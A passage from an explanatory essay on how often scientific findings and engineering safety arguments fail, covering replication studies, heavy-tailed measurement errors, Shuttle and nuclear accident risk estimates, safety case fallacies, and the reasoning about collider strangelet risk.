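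A result is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data lead to the same conclusion. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data. About 74% of their analyses supported the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% supported the opposite conclusion. This gives some support to Ioannidis's concern about bias. If about a quarter of reasonable analyses show no clear effect, a researcher who wants a positive result can often get one without doing anything that looks improper.

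Replicability, the third test, requires new data and is the hardest of the three to pass. Passing one test is a poor predictor of passing another. SCORE found only weak relationships between its measures of credibility.

### Large replication projects

Several earlier projects had each repeated studies in a single field. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) covered psychology. Colin Camerer and colleagues covered laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Florian Cova and colleagues (2018) covered experimental philosophy. Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated laboratory studies of cancer. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) repeated Brazilian researchers' experiments on cells and rodents. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports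 the SCORE replications.

| Field | Sample | Definition of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 studies with positive results | Significant, same direction | 36% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 experiments | Significant, same direction | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 experiments | Significant, same direction | 62% |
| Experimental philosophy (2018) | 40 studies | Several measures | About 70% |
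| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 positive effects | Passed at least three of five tests | 40% |
| Brazilian biomedicine (2025) | 47 experiments | Five separate criteria | 15% to 45% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | Significant, same pattern | 49% |

Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between the smaller projects may mean very little. In a project with 18 experiments, one more success or failure changes the rate by almost 6 points. In SCORE, the rates for disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics (24 papers) to 63.1% in education (13 papers), but chance could easily produce a spread of that size.

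Replication rates depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result is statistically significant. This test is lenient because the original data count towards confirming the original result, which was nearly always significant. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls within the new estimate's margin of error. A replication can fail this stricter test despite finding a real effect, if that effect is smaller than the original paper reported.

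Effects were usually smaller in the replications than in the original papers. The typical correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so the typical relationship explained about 6% of the differences between people in the original papers and about 1% in the replications. In the cancer project, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers, and in the Brazilian project, the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications. Someone who uses a published effect to make a prediction should expect it to be too large even if the finding is real.

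Some decline would happen even if nobody had made a mistake. The projects mostly selected positive results, and a study is more likely to be positive if chance has exaggerated the effect. Replications are not selected for their results, so they tend to find smaller effects.

To estimate how many of the SCORE claims were true, one can adjust the success rate as one would adjust an AI checker's flag rate. Suppose that a false claim has a 2.5% chance of appearing to succeed, since 5% of tests of a non-existent effect are significant and half of those point the right way. The replications had an average chance of about 93% of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported. The share of claims that are true is then

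(49.3% − 2.5%) / (93% − 2.5%) = 52%.

But if real effects are smaller than reported, the replications had less power than this. With 70% power, the estimated share of true claims rises to 69%. So the results are compatible with about half to two-thirds of the claims being true. That is better than Ioannidis's title suggests, but still poor.

Even this range depends on the simplifying assumption that effects are either real or absent. In 9.7% of the SCORE papers, the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern, about four times the share that chance would produce even if every claim were false. Some effects may really differ between times and places. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. Any of these choices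 could change the result.

Replicators make mistakes too. The Brazilian teams completed 143 replications, but an independent committee accepted only 97 as valid. The choice of studies can also bias the results. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments but repeated only 50, partly because the original papers left out many details. SCORE's teams chose studies they had the time and money to repeat, and nobody knows whether expensive studies are more reliable than cheap ones.

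People can predict fairly well which findings will replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. When no replication exists, the judgement of several knowledgeable people is therefore useful, and a surprising result from a small study deserves less confidence than the average replication rate suggests.

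### Stated uncertainties that are too small

Physics and engineering depend more on measured quantities, such as the strength of a steel, than on yes-or-no findings. Scientists normally give these quantities with a standard error, which indicates how far the measured value is likely to be from the true one. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the measured value falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, and should miss by more than five standard errors about once in 1.7 million measurements.

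In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron with later, far more precise ones. The true values fell outside the stated uncertainty ranges much more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so the error was about four times the stated uncertainty.

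Physicists can estimate random error by repeating a measurement and looking at the scatter. But a badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not reveal the error. Physicists have to judge how large such errors might be, and they can't easily allow for one they haven't thought of. They may also stop looking for errors once their result agrees with the accepted value, so a series of measurements can agree closely and all be wrong.

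David Bailey's much larger study, *Not Normal* (2017), used 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He took the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided it by its stated uncertainty. As many as about one in 20 pairs differed by more than five standard errors, which is up to 100,000 times more than the normal distribution predicts. Medical researchers estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

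Bailey found that Student's t-distributions described the differences much better than the normal distribution. These distributions have heavy tails, which means that large errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Many of the differences were close to the Cauchy distribution, the most extreme t-distribution commonly used by statisticians. The table compares the normal distribution with the Cauchy and with a less extreme t-distribution with two degrees of freedom.

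| Size of difference | Normal | Student's t | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard errors | 4.6% | 18% | 30% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 9.5% | 20% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 3.8% | 13% |
| More than 10 | Practically zero | 1.0% | 6.3% |

Differences of more than two standard errors occur about four to six times as often as they would under a normal distribution, and differences of more than five occur tens of thousands of times as often or more. Stated uncertainties are therefore reasonable for estimating the chance of ordinary errors but very unreliable for rare ones.

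In 2011, the OPERA team in particle physics reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The difference was six times its standard error, which under a normal distribution would occur by chance about once in 500 million tries. Most physicists doubted the result because so much other evidence supports the speed of light as a limit, and the OPERA team asked others to look for an error. The team later found a badly connected optical cable in its timing system.

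The same problem could affect the pressure vessel. Suppose the engineer's figure of one in ten million rests on an estimate of the vessel's strength, and the vessel will fail only if that estimate is more than 5.2 standard errors too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of this is about one in ten million. If they follow the t-distribution in the table, it is about 1.8%, or one in 57. The engineer could have used an accurate average strength and done every calculation correctly, and been wrong only in assuming that large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies.

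## Engineering predictions compared with outcomes

Once a system has run for long enough, we can compare its predicted chance of failure with what happened. NASA management's estimate for the Space Shuttle was more than 1,000 times too low. The estimate from a much more careful study of nuclear reactors seems to have been about 4 to 10 times too low. Airliners and some other systems do fail very rarely, but the evidence for this comes mostly from experience, not from the original safety argument.

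### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

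NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about one in a million at management's figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 39% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The record practically rules out management's figure, but it is too short to test the engineers' figure closely. Two losses are compatible with an average risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

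In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. The hindsight figures in the table come from a newspaper summary of this work that Pearlman (2011) quotes in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*.

| Basis | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Management's estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
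| Engineers' estimate | About 1 in 100 |
| Two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| Hindsight, flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
| Hindsight, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |
| Hindsight, end of the programme | 1 in 90 |

The hindsight figures are uncertain too. If they are right, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%, so either NASA was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, cite the same analysis but give 1 in 12 for the first flight. They also estimate that a detailed risk calculation just before the Challenger accident would have understated the risk by a factor of about five, mainly because it would have left out the dangers that the two accidents later revealed.

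Management had little evidence for its estimate. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. A range safety officer had instead counted failures of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk.

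Officials also treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rockets on several flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something.

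### What a record without failures can show

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. To see what such a record is worth, suppose each flight has the same independent chance p of failure. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of n flights without a failure satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, is 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3.

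| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 8 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The 24 successful flights were therefore compatible with a risk of loss as high as 1 in 8 per flight. Supporting management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone would have required about 300,000 flights in a row without a loss.

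The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A single pressure vessel that runs for 30 years without failing shows only that the risk is probably below 1 in 10 per year. A thousand vessels of the same design running for the same period without a failure would lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times the engineer's figure.

The rule also requires future trials to resemble past ones. Challenger took off in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and cold makes rubber seals less flexible, so even the limit of 1 in 8 did not properly apply to that flight.

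Partial failures can provide much more information than a count of losses. Feynman pointed out that a system with a substantial risk will usually have problems and near misses within a reasonable number of trials. The eroded seals gave NASA such a warning before the accident.

### Nuclear core damage

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident with probabilistic risk assessment. They list sequences of failures that could badly damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the results. The first full study of this kind, the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

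Benjamin and colleagues compare this prediction with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so Benjamin and colleagues think the risk at the time of the study may have been as much as ten times the prediction.

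Bad luck could explain some of the difference. If accidents are independent and λ is the average number in a given period, the chance of exactly x accidents is

e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!.

At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 15,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.75 accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. The study also concerned American reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

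Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study was roughly right about the risks it covered, because only Fukushima came from a type of risk that analysts already knew. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a factor the study had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that existing analyses did not cover. This explanation is plausible, although accidents are easy to sort this way after they have happened, and it suggests that the main errors were omissions.

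Another common error is to multiply probabilities as if failures were independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric gave its reactors a one in a million chance per year of catastrophic failure. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would each fail once in 100 years, and 0.01³ is one in a million. Raju applies the same reasoning to Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be roughly one in 100 billion.

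Manufacturers now give much lower core-damage rates for newer designs. Raju reports about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for a Russian reactor in India. If all past reactors had been as safe as the AP1000 figure implies, the chance of even one core-damage accident by the end of 2012 would have been less than 1%.

Raju concludes that the true rate is above 1 in 10 million with a confidence of 1 minus 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The chance of a flaw in Raju's analysis is far larger than 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so the stated confidence can't be taken literally, and Raju accepts that it depends on the model. The paper misdates the Three Mile Island accident to 1977, but this does not affect the result. The conclusion is convincing for past reactors, and Raju shows that it holds even when safety is assumed to have improved greatly over time. It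 is less convincing for new designs, which were designed to remove some of the old weaknesses but still share others.

### Which accidents and reactors to count

Even the observed accident rate is open to dispute. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in reactors used for power generation. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, lists several other estimates, including one by Cochran that counts some experimental reactors.

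| Who counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Raju's list and Rose and Sweeting's list are both meant to cover commercial or power reactors, but only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear on both. Raju also includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting omit these but include a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland.

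Raju also counts Fukushima differently from Rose and Sweeting. Three reactors melted down there. Raju counts three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years, while Rose and Sweeting count one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all the meltdowns. Raju's method is right for the average number of damaged reactors per reactor-year, but Rose and Sweeting's is better for judging how much the rate could vary by chance, because the formula for that assumes independent accidents. Their four accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years.

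These choices change the rate by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the gap between any of the rates and the manufacturers' figures, but large enough to affect whether the 1975 study looks slightly or badly wrong. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a more cautious prediction of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, there should have been about one core-damage accident, but the paper counts three to five.

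Siu and colleagues object that all such comparisons treat reactors as interchangeable. Recent calculations for 61 American reactors range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and operators have made many improvements after accidents and risk studies. A worldwide average is therefore a poor estimate for any particular plant today.

This objection is right about individual plants, but the method of calculation can still be tested, because the number of accidents across a varied group of reactors should be close to the sum of the predictions for each one. A fair test would use the predictions engineers made for those reactors at the time. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between calculations and experience gives analysts good reason to re-examine their methods.

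The American record alone is too short to settle the question. It contains one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculate that this is compatible with a rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. The recent calculations average about 1 in 20,000, well within this range. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%.

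More years of operation will test the predictions only slowly. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, reports that 415 reactors are in operation worldwide. If none of them had a core-damage accident for ten years, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. Supporting the AP1000 figure would take about 14,000 years without such an accident at the present number of reactors.

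Researchers can get more data by including smaller accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely on the official international severity scale. Rose and Sweeting find that the rate of known incidents and accidents fell from 1% per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, which suggests that operators were learning. But these counts depend on reporting. The United States had 54 known accidents, when it would have had about 15 at the rate seen in other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or the public heard about more of them.

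### Errors of calculation, model and theory

A prediction can fail because of wrong arithmetic, a model that leaves something out, or a mistaken understanding of nature. Ord and colleagues distinguish these three causes and give a historical example of each.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units, while NASA's software expected metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.4 newtons, so the navigators worked with figures that were wrong by that factor. Each piece of software could have passed a check on its own, because the error was in how they fitted together. (Ord and colleagues call the spacecraft the Mars Climate "Observer", which is harmless here.)

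A model failure led the Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to predict an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the bomb, so repeating the arithmetic would not have helped. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

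Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a theory failure. In the 19th century, Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The accepted age is now about 4.5 billion years, more than 100 times greater. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat then unknown. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in 1895 the engineer John Perry showed that the Earth could be much older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed. This would make the error partly a model failure.

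A separate analysis of the pressure vessel might reveal a missing load, but only new evidence could reveal a kind of damage to steel that nobody has discovered. Castle Bravo and Kelvin's estimate show that errors in models and theories can be large, even when the people involved are among the best in their field.

### What reviewers found in finished safety cases

A safety case is a documented set of safety arguments and the evidence for them. One of the most criticised was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

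Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

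Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. People could see without hindsight that most of the hazards were unresolved, although hindsight may have made the danger look more obvious than it was. The Nimrod case is weak evidence about how common such failures are, since the inquiry happened only because an aircraft crashed.

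*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, reports on three safety cases that had not come to attention through an accident. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all European airspace. Two reviewers read them independently and found 45 fallacies, with at least two in each case.

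| Kind of fallacy | Aircraft separation | Waste storage | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that does not support the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Missing key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant material | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | 0 | 0 | 2 |
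| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

Of the 29 fallacies counted in the aircraft separation safety case, 15 were repeats of the same inference, so there were fewer distinct problems than the count suggests. In one part of the case, the writers gave four reasons to believe that the design of pilots' training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The writers also treated each region of airspace separately and did not consider what could go wrong when an aircraft passed from one region's controllers to the next, which was potentially a more serious flaw.

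The reviewers often flagged different things. In the airspace safety case, one found 10 fallacies and the other 8, with 4 in common, so together they found 14. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 4, or 20, so they may have missed about six. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because the reviewers seem to have noticed different kinds of fallacy.

Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three safety cases they examined, which makes it hard to assume that a typical safety case is free of them. The results do not show that a third or a half of safety cases are unsound, because the researchers chose cases that non-specialists could follow, and two of the three were preliminary. They also assessed the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Some fallacies may be immaterial because engineers could easily repair them with evidence they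 already have.

### Why some systems fail very rarely

Engineers have also built extremely safe systems. Commercial airliners have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, a rate more than 10,000 times lower than the Space Shuttle's. If flawed safety arguments usually led to dangerous systems, flying would be much more dangerous than it is.

This is a good reason not to treat every flawed argument as a disaster. But people's confidence in airliners comes more from their flight record than from the calculations engineers made before the first flight. By the rule of three, three million flights without a fatal accident would show that the rate is below one in a million, and the world's airlines make about that many flights in a month. A new model of aircraft takes much longer to accumulate that many flights, though the records of similar models can provide some confidence in it.

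Long operation makes a system safer only if people fix the problems it reveals. Benjamin and colleagues studied space launches, 390 of which failed in 4,378 attempts between 1957 and 1999. For the launchers they studied in detail, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared. Later designs also benefited. The American Thor rocket failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Engineers then replaced its unreliable parts to make the Delta rocket, which started with far fewer hidden flaws.

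People did not act on warnings about the Shuttle. Hamlin found that its risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after the accidents made the main dangers clear. Changes can also make a system less safe. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a new way of applying foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank raised the total risk by about 80%.

Margins protect a system against errors that nobody has found. If a vessel is built to withstand three times its expected working pressure, it will still hold even if an engineer has underestimated that pressure by half. Feynman describes how makers of aircraft engines test materials first, then individual parts, and then the complete engine, so they find most problems while fixes are still cheap. Under the aviation regulator's rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that the regulator would certify.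 A cracked turbine blade counted as a failure, even though an engine can run for some time after a crack starts. NASA gradually abandoned these margins. At one point it set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which inspectors had first found a crack.

Redundancy also helps if the backups do not all fail for the same reason. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but both will stop if it runs out of fuel. Similarly, one tsunami disabled nearly all of the backup generators at Fukushima.

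For a new system without such a record, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding an allowance for unknown risks to the calculated risk. The allowance ranges from about equal to the calculated risk for a familiar design built without much time pressure to nine times the calculated risk for new technology built in an extreme hurry. They would drop the allowance once the same or an equivalent system has been used at least 125 times and the failure rate has clearly levelled off.

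This advice is sensible for systems like the ones they studied, many of which failed in several percent of flights. But it does not justify concluding that the pressure vessel's risk is at most ten times the engineer's figure, or one in a million. Calculating a smaller risk from known causes does not reduce the risk from unknown ones. If a load left out of the calculation gives the vessel a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, that chance is the same whether the calculated risk is one in a million or one in ten million.

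## From the chance of a flawed argument to a risk estimate

When the risk given in a safety argument is very small, the true chance of an accident depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of an accident if it is flawed. Under the assumptions below, the engineer's pressure vessel has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing in a year, compared with the stated 1 in 10 million.

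### The formula

An argument is either sound or unsound, so Ord and colleagues add the two cases, with X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This follows from the basic rules of probability, so people can only reasonably disagree about the numbers that go into it.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The total is

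0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. This is about 1,000 times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

Some reports conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. This makes the first part of the sum zero but doesn't change the second part, so the reader's estimate would still be one in a million.

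The correction makes little difference to larger risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10% gives 10.001%, but adding the same amount to a risk of 0.001% doubles the risk. Ord and colleagues also point out that the extra analysis is worthwhile only when the stakes are high. An additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same chance of a house fire does not.

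### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues consider errors of theory, model and calculation separately. For example, someone who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might take Newton's law of gravity as the theory. The model would contain the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets, and would leave out details such as the asteroid's internal structure. The calculations would give the asteroid's path.

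A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's law is not exactly right, but it is good enough for many purposes. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer's theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.2%. The chance that all three are right is 98.1%, which leaves a 1.9% chance that the argument fails. Even perfect software for the calculations would only reduce this to 1.1%.

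The formula sets a stricter standard for calculations than for theories and models, because even a harmless slip in the arithmetic makes C false. It is better to count only material errors in all three. Ord and colleagues also assume that calculation errors are independent of the choice of model. This is doubtful, because a more detailed model may be more accurate but require longer calculations, with more chances for error.

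The larger difficulty is estimating the chance that the theory or the model is wrong. For calculations, Ord and colleagues start from hospital studies in which about 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. They reason that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to correct errors, but are not enormously better, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. There are no similar studies of how often theories fail, though there are historical examples, such as the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, which lasted for more than 30 years.

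### The strangelet argument

Ord and colleagues test their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb ordinary atomic nuclei, and might keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

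Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review for Brookhaven, that established physics "firmly excluded" such disasters. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, relied more on observation in looking for a limit on the risk.

Natural particles called cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. But Dar and colleagues noticed a gap in this reassuring argument. A strangelet made on the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and would probably break up, whereas a collider might make slow ones that survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which could also make slow strangelets:

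1. They estimated how often heavy nuclei collide almost head-on in space.
2. Any slow strangelets would collect in the gas that forms new stars.
3. A strangelet would eventually convert its star into strange matter, and the star would explode much like a supernova.
4. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had increased the number of supernovae by half.
5. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet must therefore be less than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk is below two in a billion per year.

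Each of these stages involves several smaller ones, and Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in total. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of an error in the calculation or the model, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9999³⁰,

or about 0.3%. They chose a low error rate for this illustration. At their own figure of one in a thousand for a simple calculation, the chance would be about 3%.

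Ord and colleagues say, slightly misleadingly, that 0.3% would easily overshadow the risk estimate of two in a billion. The 0.3% is the chance of a flaw, while two in a billion is a limit on the chance of disaster. To compare them, we have to multiply the 0.3% by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The product exceeds two in a billion if that chance is more than about one in 1.5 million.

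The physicist Adrian Kent had already made a similar point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), arguing that a very small limit on a risk requires at least as much confidence in every assumption behind it. He then looked for assumptions that might be false. For example, a strangelet might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. It could then destroy the Earth, but hardly any strangelets made in space would survive long enough to end up in a star, so the supernova rate would not be evidence about the danger. Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not claim that the risk was large.

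Dar and colleagues also misinterpreted their result. They concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the limit does not show this. At two in a billion per year, 500 million years would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The mistake does not affect the limit for a single year.

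### The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a flaw in many arguments of this type, five years after RHIC started running. Even if almost all planets like the Earth were destroyed early on, anyone alive to consider the question would live on one that survived. The Earth's long survival therefore doesn't prove that such disasters are rare.

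Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC, which is fair, but it matters much less for strangelets than for some other dangers. Dar and colleagues relied on distant stars, which people on Earth could have watched explode without being harmed. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves say that old stars and the other planets in the solar system provide good evidence against strangelets and black holes. The flaw is most serious for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

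To replace the faulty evidence on vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such a disaster happens less than about once in a billion years at any given place. They then assumed that colliders are at most a thousandth as dangerous as natural collisions, which limits the risk from colliders to one in a trillion per year.

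Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that this correction contained a fundamental error. A disaster that can only destroy existing planets is no more likely to spare one that formed early than one that formed late, so the Earth's date of formation provides no information about how often such disasters happen. This objection is right for asteroids and strangelets, but it is weak for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming in the regions it destroyed.

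Kent's other criticism is harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review showed only that colliders were less than a tenth as dangerous as natural collisions, which would put the limit on the risk at one in ten billion. Tegmark and Bostrom would need to be almost certain of the less cautious assumptions to justify a limit of one in a trillion. Their starting point also has only 99.9% confidence, which allows a one in a thousand chance of being misled by luck.

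Kent's papers have errors too. His 2005 comment prints the key fraction in Tegmark and Bostrom's formula upside down, and in 2015 he corrected a risk figure in his 2003 paper that was twice the correct value. Neither error affects his conclusions. But these papers came from a small group of experts who had every reason to be careful, because they were writing about the possible end of the world. It would be hard to argue from their record that the chance of a flaw in such work is only one in a million.

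### The limit for the Large Hadron Collider

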